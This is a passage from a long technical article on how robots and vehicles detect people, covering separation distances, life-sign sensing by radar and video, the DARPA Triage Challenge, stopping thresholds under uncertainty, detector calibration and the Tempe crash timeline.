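| Sh | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it begins to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
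| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.2 m |
| C + Zd + Zr | Allowances for how far a body part can enter the sensing field unnoticed, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.2 m |
| **Sp** | **Protective separation distance** | **1.3 m** |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total. The formula refers to a person, but a machine can apply it without recognising one. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) used laser scanners to measure the position and speed of "humans (or any moving objects)" and stopped the robot for either.

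The formula's legal standing has grown. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066 and put the separation distance in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to comply with it. IBF Solutions reports that the European Union listed the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who applies it can now presume that the robot meets the Machinery Directive requirements that the standard covers.

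Slow sensing makes the distance much longer. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021), a test protocol from a European research project, calculates a distance of 2.515 metres for the same two speeds. The laser sensor and software in its example take 0.4 seconds to detect a person, compared with the 0.1 seconds allowed above. The extra 0.3 seconds adds 0.78 metres, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second.

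The inputs also change after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, heavier loads, wear and dirty sensors among the causes. In its example, the required separation is 1.90 metres, so a person 2 metres away appears to have 10 centimetres to spare. Under the actual conditions, the same person is 86 centimetres too close. A robot that relies on the stopping time it had when new can therefore hit someone it has detected.

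### Why stopping for everything works in a factory cell

A factory cell suits these methods because its owner controls what is in it. The objects are few and known in advance, so an installer can label the workpieces once. The people are trained adults, and stopping the robot delays production by a few seconds. Vu's article also assumes that a robot is dangerous when it moves and safe when it stands still, which is usually true in a factory cell.

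ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) excludes household robots, medical robots and robots that serve the public. If a car followed the same rule at 50 kilometres per hour, reacting in half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would travel about 21 metres before it stopped. A pedestrian can walk 4 metres in that time, so the separation distance is about 25 metres before any allowances. The car would have to brake for everyone on the pavement within that range. It would also have to brake for parked cars, since each is large enough to contain a person and hides the space behind it. A stationary car is not always safe either, for example on a level crossing.

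In a home, a sofa, a full laundry basket or a bed with a rumpled duvet could hide somebody, and nobody will label every object and update the list when the furniture moves. A care robot also can't keep its distance from a person it has to lift. Force limits work better here. A robot vacuum cleaner can bump into table legs and ankles alike because it is too light and slow to injure anyone.

In rescue work, stopping can itself harm people. Almost all the space in a collapsed building is unknown in FreeMove's sense, so a digging robot that avoided all unknown space would leave the survivors buried. Defaulting to human can keep a robot from injuring people, but a rescue robot also has to find them.

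### Learned person detection in factories

Needless stops cost money even in a factory. A robot slows down for a driverless vehicle delivering parts to its cell just as it would for a worker. To avoid this, Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed multiplying Sh, the walking term in the separation distance, by a factor T, which is 1 for a human and 0 for anything else. They estimated that this could cut the distance by more than half.

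In the worked example, setting T to 0 reduces the distance from 1.3 metres to 0.5. If the program mistakes a worker for a vehicle, the robot will keep moving until the worker is half a metre away. It then needs half a second to stop, and in that time the worker can walk 0.8 metres. The authors also suggest that T could be a probability. A worker whom the program scored at 0.5 would then get half the walking allowance, even though the score has no effect on how fast the worker walks.

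Their prototype used heat to distinguish people from machines, treating anything above 24 °C as human. With a narrow-angle thermal camera, it could distinguish one volunteer from an empty room at up to 4 metres. With a wide-angle camera, the readings beyond 2 metres were about the same whether he was there or not. Like the heat-avoiding robot in Murphy's story, the prototype could harmlessly mistake a hot motor for a person, but it could also endanger a well-covered worker by failing to detect them.

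More recent projects use neural networks for the same purpose. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype, developed by two German research institutes, that uses cameras and a learned detector to distinguish people from driverless vehicles. The robot slows when a person enters the middle zone and stops when one enters the inner zone, but does not slow down for vehicles. A separate motion detector, which uses no machine learning, is meant to detect people who are partly hidden or wearing protective clothing that was not in the network's training data. Both detectors might miss someone standing still in such clothing. A worker walking close behind a vehicle is another case to test, because the program has to ignore the vehicle's movement.

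The institute says its system detects people reliably even in difficult conditions, but the project description contains no error rates or claim of certification. It describes the safety of AI components as an open issue, and in late 2025 the researchers held a workshop with manufacturers and representatives of TÜV testing bodies to discuss what could be achieved.

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, went further and used neural networks to locate individual parts of the body. A hand can bear a harder knock than a head, so their robot could move faster when only a hand was near. In a screw-driving task, this shortened the work cycle by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment. The method also introduces a new kind of error, because a robot that mistook a head for a hand could strike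 it too fast. Although the title calls the framework compliant, Bricher and Müller state that it is neither certified nor ready for use, and they acknowledge that they tested it on few people and tasks.

The risk in these projects depends on whether the learned detector can cancel stops that a simple scanner triggers. If it can only add stops, people are no worse protected than before when it misses someone. But the gains in speed come from letting it cancel stops, and then when it misses someone, that person loses protection the scanner would have provided.

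*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses camera tracking only to plan the robot's slow and stop zones, and relies on a laser scanner to trigger the stop. The camera records where people spend their time in the cell, and software proposes new zone boundaries from these records. During operation, the scanner measures the distance to whatever comes near. The robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is clear, slows steadily as the distance shrinks and stops at the inner boundary. If the tracking overlooks some workers, the proposed zones may suit the work badly, but the scanner will still stop the robot for those workers, provided an engineer has checked the zones against the separation formula.

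## Telling a living person from a mannequin or a corpse by sensor

A rescue robot has to detect whether a figure is alive because it must choose where to dig first, but a robot that stops for every obstacle doesn't need to make this distinction. A mannequin, a corpse and an unconscious person can all lie in the same position in the same clothes. Whether a machine can tell them apart depends on what its sensor measures and how long it has to measure it.

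### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | Physical quantity | Trait of a body | What else shows that trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible light reflected from surfaces | Shape, clothing, skin colour | Mannequins, statues, posters, corpses |
| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation that surfaces give off | Warmth | Hot pipes, engines, animals, sunlit stone, the recently dead |
| Lidar | Delay and strength of reflected laser light | Position and three-dimensional shape | Mannequins, coats on hooks, corpses |
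| Radar | Delay, strength and phase of reflected radio waves | Wet tissue, and its movement | Metal, wet materials, animals, fans |
| Touch | Force of contact | Resistance to pressure | Any solid object |
| Capacitance | Change in the electric field around an electrode | Flesh that conducts electricity | Metal, wet cloth, meat, corpses |

A clothed mannequin is hard to tell from a person by camera because its maker copied the traits that a camera registers. A program may detect the stiff hands or painted eyes from nearby, but it has little to distinguish the figure from a person at a distance or when the face is turned away. A corpse may look no different from a living person.

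A thermal camera tells the mannequin from the person more easily. A surface's radiation grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so bare skin at 33 °C gives off about 19 per cent more than a wall at 20 °C, while an unheated mannequin gives off about as much as the wall. But if the sun has warmed the wall to 33 °C, the person disappears against it in the image. Al-Naji, Perera and colleagues (2019), in *Life Signs Detector Using a Drone in Disaster Zones*, note that insulating clothing causes the same problem. Window glass blocks the infrared that the camera detects, so it can hide somebody in a closed car.

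A body also stays warm for some time after death. Suppose a dead person's skin starts at 33 °C in a room at 20 °C and the difference halves every four hours (the rate is invented, and real bodies cool faster or slower depending on size, clothing and draughts). The factory prototype by Himmelsbach and colleagues, which treated anything above 24 °C as human, would count this body as human for nearly seven hours. It would also miss a living person whose face and hands had cooled below 24 °C in the snow.

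Lidar measures the distance to many points on a surface by timing the reflections of laser light. Arora, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Using Multi-channel 3D Lidar for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, used a unit that produces four images at once, showing distance, the strength of the returning light, the reflectivity of each surface, and near-infrared light from sources other than its own laser. Seventeen volunteers each completed six trials assembling pipe fittings next to a robot arm, wearing a high-visibility jacket in three of them. The team prepared 14,000 labelled images to train and check a neural network that draws a box around the person.

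A mannequin in the same jacket would look much the same in all four images, because none of them records anything unique to a living body. The labelling also used movement as a proxy for being human. Software removed whatever stayed still and drew rough boxes around what had moved, and the team then adjusted the boxes by hand. This saves work on a factory floor where only people and robots move, but it could miss people in a disaster zone, where those most in need of help may be lying still.

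Radar waves pass through cloth, plasterboard and dry brick, but reflect off metal and wet material, including human tissue. The strength of an echo does not reliably show what caused it, since at 24 GHz a metal corner with 10-centimetre edges can reflect more than an adult.

A capacitive sensor works only at close range, typically a few centimetres. Salty, water-rich flesh changes the field around its electrode much more than dry plastic does, so a robot with such a sensor in its gripper could tell a human hand from a mannequin's. But a corpse keeps its water and salt, so the sensor would probably respond to it much as it does to a living person, just as a phone's touchscreen responds to a sausage about as well as to a finger. A touch sensor that registers only force cannot distinguish a shoulder from a firm cushion, but it might detect a pulse if the robot could hold a fingertip steadily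 against someone's neck.

Combining sensors helps a machine tell a mannequin from a person. A figure with the shape of a person, the temperature of the floor and the electrical properties of plastic is probably not a person, although someone's artificial leg could give the same three readings. A corpse is still hard to tell from a living person because for some hours it keeps the same shape, warmth and water content. It has no breathing or heartbeat, but a machine can detect those only by measuring repeatedly over several seconds.

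### Breathing and heartbeat by radar

Radar can measure these movements through the phase of its echo. A radio wave rises and falls in a regular cycle, and its phase is the point it has reached in that cycle, with 2π radians to a full cycle. When a chest moves a distance x towards the radar, the wave has x less to travel on the way out and x less on the way back. The path shortens by 2x, and each wavelength of path is worth 2π radians, so:

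phase shift = 2π × 2x / wavelength = 4π × x / wavelength

A 24 GHz radar signal has a wavelength of 12.5 millimetres. Breathing that moves the chest by 5 millimetres shifts the echo's phase by about 5 radians, or four-fifths of a cycle. A heartbeat that moves it by 0.3 millimetres shifts the phase by about 0.3 radians. The radar would have to resolve two trillionths of a second to detect the same heartbeat from the echo's delay.

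The program then uses a filter to separate the two movements by their rate, since an adult at rest usually breathes 12 to 20 times a minute and has a pulse of 60 to 100. The separation is imperfect because the chest doesn't rise and fall in a pure sine wave. Breathing at 15 times a minute also produces weaker signals at 30, 45 and 60 times a minute, the last of which matches a slow pulse. The heartbeat moves the chest only 6 per cent as far as breathing does, so even a weak signal can hide the heartbeat or be mistaken for it.

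Shorter wavelengths give a larger phase shift. At 60 GHz, the same heartbeat shifts the phase by 0.75 radians. But brick and concrete weaken short waves more, so a radar for searching rubble needs longer ones. At 3 GHz, the heartbeat shifts the phase by less than 0.04 radians. The echo also weakens with distance, and in open air a body 8 metres away returns a sixteenth of the power it would at 4 metres.

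The formula applies to everything that moves in the beam. A casualty who shifts by 2 centimetres adds 20 radians of phase at 24 GHz, more than 60 times the effect of the heartbeat. If the radar itself sways by 1 millimetre, the phase of every echo shifts by a radian, so a ground robot measures better when it stands still, and a hovering drone is a poor platform. Only movement along the line between the radar and the chest changes the length of the path. If the chest moves at 80 degrees to that line, 5 millimetres of breathing movement change the distance to the radar by less than 1 millimetre.

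*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a team's entry in the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition for robots that find and assess casualties. The team compared its sensors with chest belts worn by volunteers. Its radar gave promising heart rates while a person sat still, but the person's other movements could mask the signal.

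### Breathing and pulse by video

An ordinary camera can measure breathing from the brightness of the chest. As the chest rises, cloth and skin tilt slightly and reflect more or less light towards the lens, and edges such as a collar move from one pixel to the next. The change in a single pixel may be smaller than the camera's noise, so a program averages the brightness over the whole chest in each frame. If the noise is random, averaging 10,000 pixels reduces it to a hundredth of its level in one pixel. The program then looks for a regular rise and fall in the average.

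A camera can detect a pulse from changes in the colour of the skin, a method called remote photoplethysmography. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels under the surface, and because blood absorbs green light strongly, the skin reflects slightly less green after every beat. The change is too faint for a person to notice. The method needs bare skin, steady light and a still face, and it tends to work less well on darker skin, which absorbs more of the light.

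Al-Naji's group had earlier used the colour method from a drone, but only at 3 metres and with the person standing in front of it. The group turned to chest movement because a casualty's skin may be covered by clothing, debris or blood, or the casualty may be lying face down. *A Multi-Robot Platform* reports similar problems. The triage team's colour method often took about 45 seconds per reading and frequently failed without a clear view of skin. Another program needed 10 seconds of video, which the camera could not supply in low light. The team therefore used radar for a night event, even though radar has trouble with movement.

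| Difficulty | Radar | Breathing by video | Pulse by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The echo weakens steeply | The chest covers too few pixels | The face covers too few pixels |
| Clothing | Most dry cloth lets the waves through, but foil and wet layers reflect them | A thick or loose coat hides the movement | Cloth hides the skin |
| Rubble | Wet material weakens the waves and metal blocks them | Blocks the view | Blocks the view |
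| Wind | Loose sheets and branches add movement | Clothes flap | Hair and shadows move across the face |
| Moving platform | A sway of 1 millimetre outweighs a heartbeat | The whole image shifts | The face shifts and the light on it changes |

Software can remove some of the platform's movement. Perera, Khanam and colleagues (2020), in *Detection and Localisation of Life Signs from the Air*, used image registration, which lines up successive frames so that the ground stays in the same place. Registration cannot remove the flapping of a jacket, because the jacket moves relative to the ground, as a breathing chest does.

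### One drone, eight volunteers and a mannequin

Al-Naji and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether a camera on a drone can tell a living person from a dead one. Four men and four women, aged 20 to 40 and of varied ethnic origin, lay on the ground and breathed normally. The team judged that a study with corpses would be hard to justify at so early a stage, so they used a fully clothed mannequin, 1.96 metres tall with a realistic face and a black wig, in place of a dead person. A drone carrying a GoPro camera filmed all nine from a height of 4 to 8 metres in four poses: on the back, on the side facing the camera, on the side facing away, and on the stomach.

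OpenPose, a program that marks the joints of a human body in an image, located the neck, shoulders and hips. It also located them on the mannequin, so this step did not distinguish the mannequin from a person. The team's software then selected the upper torso, averaged its brightness in every frame, filtered out noise from the drone's movement and counted the brightness peaks over 30 seconds of video.

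| Subject | Recordings | Peaks in 30 seconds | Program's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight volunteers | 32 | 7 to 13 | Alive every time |
| One mannequin | 4 | 0 or 1 | Deceased every time |

If each peak was one breath, the volunteers breathed 14 to 26 times a minute. The program also gave the right answer for a recording of a volunteer and the mannequin lying side by side.

The paper reports 100 per cent accuracy under the test conditions. Four recordings of the same person are not four independent tests, however, so the sample for misses is eight people. All eight were healthy adults, recorded on calm, bright days. Even if they had been a random sample of casualties, finding all of them would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to 31 per cent. The test for false life signs used one mannequin, which the team says a human observer could recognise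 as artificial from about 8 metres.

Al-Naji and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the daylight, the calm air and the need for a human operator. Above 8 metres, the chest covered too few pixels for the method to work. UniSA's announcement, *World first study with drone cameras able to identify survivors*, says the system also needs further tests in bad weather and on partly hidden bodies.

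The result supports the general claim that a camera a few metres up can detect a healthy person's breathing when little else is moving. It doesn't support the program's second label, "deceased". The program has only two labels and uses this one whenever it finds no regular movement, so it labelled an object that had never been alive "deceased". A life-sign detector needs an equivalent of the "unknown" state in the factory system FreeMove. It should report "no life signs found" instead of "deceased", and "not measurable" if wind, a thick coat or a bad angle spoiled the recording.

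### Heartbeats under rubble

Cameras are no use for finding someone under a collapsed building, so rescuers use radar. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US Department of Homeland Security developed FINDER (Finding Individuals for Disaster and Emergency Response), a microwave radar about the size of a small suitcase. It sends waves into the rubble and searches the echoes for signs of the small, regular movements of breathing and heartbeat.

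Two FINDER prototypes went to Nepal after a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck on 25 April 2015. JPL reports that FINDER helped to locate four men in the village of Chautara, two in a collapsed textile factory and two in another building. According to DHS, they were under as much as 3 metres of bricks, mud and other debris. Nextgov's *NASA Technology Located Four Trapped Earthquake Victims in Nepal* (2015) describes this as the device's first use in the field, days after the earthquake.

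Tests before the earthquake had produced larger figures. Science Times (2015) gives ranges of up to 9 metres through debris, 6 metres through solid concrete and 30 metres in open air, and Popular Science also reports about 9 metres for crushed rock. The device has succeeded at these distances, but a rescue crew should not assume that it will find everyone within them. Steel, water and metal sheeting in real buildings weaken or block the signal on its way in and on its way out.

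The four rescues are strong evidence that the method can work in a real disaster, on people who had been trapped for days, but they are not enough to calculate a miss rate. To do that, crews would have to dig where FINDER registered nothing and count the people who had been alive there at the time of the scan. They rarely have a reason to do this, so news coverage of rescue radar tends to include its successes but not its misses, which usually go unrecorded.

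Nextgov also reports that FINDER can distinguish a human's breathing or heartbeat from the movement of an animal. This is plausible for a rat, whose heart beats several hundred times a minute. But a large dog at rest can have the same pulse as a person, so rate alone would not separate the two. Rescuers can also cause false alarms if they stand in the beam, because the sensor picks up their breathing.

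### Actors and mannequins in the DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA, a US Department of Defense research agency, ran the Triage Challenge over three years to encourage better ways of sorting casualties by urgency. In its systems competition, teams sent drones and ground robots into staged disasters to find casualties and assess them without touching them.

*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes field tests of this kind with 20 simulated casualties, some of them volunteers and others medical mannequins used to train army medics. A few lay under debris or sat inside vehicles. Fog, dust and background noise interfered with the sensors.

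The rules of the 2025 event, set out in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, gave life signs less weight than location or severe bleeding. A correct location earned 5 points. A correct answer on severe bleeding earned 4, and a wrong one lost 2. A heart rate within 5 beats a minute of the true value earned 1 point, as did a breathing rate within 3 breaths. Wrong heart and breathing rates carried no penalty, so teams had a reason to guess. A program that reported 75 beats a minute for everybody would have scored on some casualties without measuring anything.

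A single run is also weak evidence of how well a system performs. DART, the top team in 2025, scored 536 points in one run and 192 in the other, while Coordinated Robotics, in third place, scored 267 and 279.

The final ran from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training ground in College Station, Texas. According to DARPA, robots had 15 minutes in the first test to locate as many casualties as they could, and each false alarm lowered the score. A separate, optional test covered heart and breathing rates for casualties with different levels of activity. Herschbach (2026), writing for the University of Maryland in *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*, reports that the university's team won the main prize of $1.5 million and another $12,500 for measuring vital signs accurately.

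UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, a Polish summary of an Ars Technica report, explains how the Maryland team's robot dogs measured vital signs. A camera under the gripper recorded small colour changes in the face to estimate heart rate, and a 3D camera tracked the chest to measure breathing. In the semi-final, the robots worked with two medics in two 25-minute scenes, the aftermath of a tornado by day and an attack on a military base by night. The robots and medics together found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half.

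That comparison covers the whole system, from the drones overhead to the map on the medics' tablets, so it is good evidence for sending robots ahead to search but much weaker evidence for life-sign sensing in particular. The team also steered its machines by hand for almost 40 per cent of each run, so the result does not apply to robots acting alone.

The choice of casualties limits what the competition can show about telling the living from the dead. Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, describes a rehearsal by the Maryland team with about two dozen victims. Most were role players, but two were mannequins that talk and appear to breathe, pulsate and bleed. Mannequins count as casualties in such exercises, so a robot that correctly identified one as not alive and left it off the map would have missed a casualty under the rules. The form that robots had to complete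 in 2025 had entries for bleeding, breathing, injuries and alertness, but none for death.

The role players pose a different problem, because their injuries are simulated and they have healthy hearts and normal circulation. Someone who has lost a lot of blood often has a weak pulse and pale, cold skin, because the body diverts blood to its vital organs. The colour signal is therefore likely to be faintest in the people who most need a medic. UA.News reports that Jeremy Pamplin, who manages the programme at DARPA, said the teams' models still have to be checked on data from real trauma patients, since the teams trained them mainly under simulated conditions.

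### Why missing life signs do not show death

A chest that moves by a few millimetres at a steady 15 times a minute very probably belongs to a living body. A fan, a flapping sheet or a mannequin built with a pump inside can produce a similar signal, but few things in a disaster zone do so by chance. When a sensor finds no such movement, there are many more possible explanations, and death is only one of them.

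Suppose a rescue radar scans 100 living people and 100 corpses (the figures are invented). It detects signs of life in 80 of the living people, and also in 2 of the corpses because a rescuer was breathing nearby.

| | Alive | Dead | Share alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life signs registered | 80 | 2 | 98 per cent |
| No life signs registered | 20 | 98 | 17 per cent |

A crew that took the second row for dead would be right about most of them and would abandon 20 living people.

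A second scan would find 16 of those 20 if misses were independent, but some misses have causes that persist. If a steel sheet covers somebody's chest, or the chest moves across the beam instead of along it, a second scan from the same spot will fail for the same reason as the first. Moving the radar to the other side of the pile therefore helps more than scanning twice from one place.

Severe cold can prevent even a well-placed sensor from detecting a living person, because it slows breathing and heartbeat. Someone who breathes four times a minute would produce two peaks in the 30 seconds of video that the drone program analysed, too few to establish a rhythm. The volunteers produced at least seven peaks and the mannequin at most one. Shallow breathing is also hard to detect, because a chest that moves by half a millimetre gives a 24 GHz radar a tenth of the normal signal.

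Even a perfect sensor would not settle whether a body is a corpse. A person whose heart has just stopped has no pulse and soon stops breathing, yet rescuers can sometimes revive them with chest compressions and a defibrillator. Doctors are also reluctant to declare a very cold patient dead before trying to warm them. Missing life signs may therefore mean someone needs help within minutes.

### Which decisions can rest on life signs

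Signs of life are a good reason for a machine to take more care. They can justify digging at one location before others, stopping an excavator, or keeping a waste compactor from starting while someone may be asleep inside. In a rescue, though, a false signal can have serious consequences, because a crew may spend hours digging towards a dog while a survivor is trapped elsewhere. A second type of sensor, such as a microphone, is worth trying before a crew starts a long dig.

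A lack of detected life signs can influence where a crew works first. A crew with one excavator and two collapsed houses may reasonably start with the house where radar has registered a heartbeat. The other house must stay on the list, and meanwhile every machine on the site should act as though someone there were alive. A robot must never drive over a body, end a search or switch to the weaker rule for handling corpses because of a negative result. A qualified person must establish death first.

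A cleaning robot in a clothes shop likewise should not conclude from a lack of breathing that a figure is a mannequin, since a customer who has collapsed may appear not to breathe either. The shopkeeper can instead mark the mannequins on the robot's map, provided the robot still keeps clear of anything lying where no mannequin should be.

Moving vehicles can hardly use life signs, because measuring them takes too long. One of the triage programs needed 10 seconds of video, and in that time a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres and a forklift at walking pace about 15. These machines have to treat every human shape as a living person and decide whether to brake from a fraction of a second of sensor data.

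## Deciding when to stop: doubt, false alarms and changing classifications

A vehicle with only a fraction of a second of sensor data often cannot identify what is in front of it, but it still has to brake or drive on. The better choice depends on how likely the object is to be a person and how much worse it is to hit someone than to stop unnecessarily.

### The threshold for stopping

Suppose a program estimates that the object ahead of a forklift is a person with probability p. If the truck drives on, it hits a person with probability p, and the designer gives that outcome a cost, C_miss. If the truck stops, it stops for nothing with probability 1 − p, at a cost C_false. Stopping has the lower expected cost when:

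p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The rule applies a general principle from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that a classifier whose errors differ in cost should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. Elkan points out that this can mean acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may reasonably decline a large card payment that is probably genuine.

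If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the truck should stop whenever the probability that the object is a person exceeds 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. It should therefore stop even if there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the object is a crate and a 0.1 per cent chance that it is a person.

Now suppose that one in every 1,000 objects in the truck's path is a person (the figures here are invented). Before the sensors pick up any detail about an object, p is 0.001, which is ten times the threshold. The threshold is so low because hitting a person is far worse than stopping needlessly, and it means the truck has to stop unless it finds evidence against a person. The odds that the object is a person start at 1 to 999 and must fall below 1 to 10,000 before the truck may drive on, so it needs a reading at least ten times as common among things as among people. If 60 per cent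 of things but only 3 per cent of people give a flat, low outline, that outline is 20 times as common among things, and the truck may go on.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only one object in 100,000 were a person, p would begin below the threshold and the truck could drive on without checking. A deployer who takes the figure from the truck's own records will set it too low, because those records leave out the people the truck failed to detect.

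The cost ratio is a moral judgement, and it is easier to assess when converted into working time. A ratio of 10,000 means accepting 10,000 needless stops to avoid hitting one person. If each stop lasts 10 seconds, that is about 28 hours of forklift time, which seems far too little to give up for a life. A ratio of a million would lower the threshold to 0.000001 and raise the evidence required to about 1,000 to 1.

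### When stopping is itself dangerous

A lorry that brakes hard on a busy motorway may cause a crash behind it, whether or not there was a person in front. The designer then needs a cost for every combination of action and outcome:

| | Nobody is there | A person is there |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 10,000 |
| Slow down | 5 | 2,000 |
| Brake hard | 200 | 200 |

If the lorry could only drive on or brake hard, it should brake when p exceeds 0.02. That is 200 times the forklift's threshold, although hitting a person is treated as equally bad in both cases. An object with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a person would justify an emergency stop for the forklift but not for the lorry.

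If slowing down is an option, then on these figures the lorry should slow once p passes about 0.0006 and brake hard only above about 0.1. Slowing also gives the sensors more time to gather evidence and shortens the lorry's stopping distance.

The danger of braking belongs in both columns, because following traffic can hit the lorry in either case. Elkan found a similar mistake in a published loan dataset, where the cost of refusing a loan depended on whether the applicant would have repaid, although the bank's cash flow after a refusal is the same either way. Leaving the danger out of the second column hardly changes the lorry's threshold, but if braking cost 5,000, the same omission would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33.

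If stopping is at least as bad as driving on, whether or not the object ahead is a person, no probability can justify stopping. A car on a level crossing with a train approaching is close to this case. Pulling over can also hurt someone, as it did in San Francisco in 2023 when a Cruise driverless taxi moved to the kerb with a woman trapped underneath.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability

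The stopping rule needs a probability, but a detector produces a confidence score. The two match only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores reflect how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of detections scored 0.8 should be correct, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under changed conditions. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), researchers have found object detectors miscalibrated even on data similar to their training data.

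An engineer can calibrate a detector by running it on labelled images it did not train on and counting how many of the objects with each score were people. If 1,000 objects received a person score of about 0.02 and 60 of them were people, the program should treat a score of 0.02 as a probability of 0.06. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that correcting scores this way, with regression models, brought them significantly closer to the true probabilities.

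Counting is much harder near a threshold of 0.0001. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 objects with a given score are people, an engineer would need about 30,000 such objects, none of them a person.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* notes that detectors by default output a score only for the most likely class, so the other scores are lost before anyone can calibrate them. An object scored 0.5 for bicycle and 0.4 for person would be reported as "bicycle, 0.5". Even if calibration cut the person score to a hundredth of its value, it would still be 40 times the forklift's threshold, but the stopping rule couldn't use it because the detector hadn't output it.

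An object that the detector misses has no score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors give no explicit measure of uncertainty for areas where they detect nothing. A program that assumes nobody is in such an area makes the mistake that FreeMove avoided in the factory with its "unknown" state.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a preprint on work in progress, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested a widely used camera detector on road scenes. They chose a threshold on clear days that kept misses to 20 per cent of objects. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent with the same threshold. Thresholds set separately for night conditions brought misses back to 20 per cent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. These figures cover several kinds of object, not only people, but a car that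 braked for every false alarm at that rate would be unusable.

Taylor and colleagues propose a setting, λ, for the number of false alarms a user will accept to avoid one missed object. The program keeps a detection if its calibrated probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). This is the same as the stopping rule if a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm, and λ = 10,000 gives the forklift's threshold. However, their detector drops every candidate scored below 0.001, so it may discard some objects that would justify a stop at that setting before the rule is applied.

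Even a well-calibrated program's probabilities need correcting when people become more or less common. Elkan derived a correction that assumes nothing else has changed. Suppose a classifier learned from images in which half the objects were people, and it gives an object a 0.01 probability of being a person. The corrected probability is about 0.00001 in a warehouse where one object in 1,000 is a person, so the forklift may go on, but about 0.001 in a shop where one in ten is, so the forklift must stop.

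*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) avoids probabilities by choosing the threshold at which a detector misses the fewest foreground pedestrians in a set of test images. This is easier to do, but zero misses in those images does not guarantee zero misses in others.

### Why looking again helps less than expected

Checking several of the many frames a camera takes each second makes up for a poor detector only to the extent that its misses are independent. If the detector misses a person in 10 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, it misses the same person in three consecutive frames only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But a dark coat that hides someone in one frame usually hides them in the next, so such misses are not independent. The table also includes a middle case, in which 5 per cent of people are invisible to the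 detector in every frame and the remaining misses occur at random.

| Cause of the misses | One frame | Three frames | Ten frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in each frame | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half random, half persistent | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Persistent | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle case, three frames leave a miss rate 50 times as high as independence would suggest, and further frames barely lower it.

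The same mistake distorts the evidence in the stopping rule. If one frame gives odds of 10 to 1 against a person being present, a program that assumes independence will treat three such frames as 1,000 to 1. If the frames share their errors completely, the evidence is still only 10 to 1. The program would then drive on after overestimating the odds that no one is there.

A view from another angle, or from a sensor that measures something else, helps more than another frame from the same camera, just as moving a rescue radar helps more than scanning twice from one place. But different sensors can fail together. The car in the Tempe crash carried lidar, radar and cameras, yet in 5.6 seconds its program never labelled the woman ahead a pedestrian. Judging by the records, the program made about ten updates a second, or more than 50 in all. If each update had independently had a 10 per cent chance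 of missing her, that many misses in a row would have been practically impossible.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. An experimental automated driving system fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting.

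The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the events from the car's data. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains the timeline below. The distances, calculated from the recorded speeds, are 2 or 3 metres longer than the NTSB's.

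| Seconds before impact | Distance | Program's label | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 102 m | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 82 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 76 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
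| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

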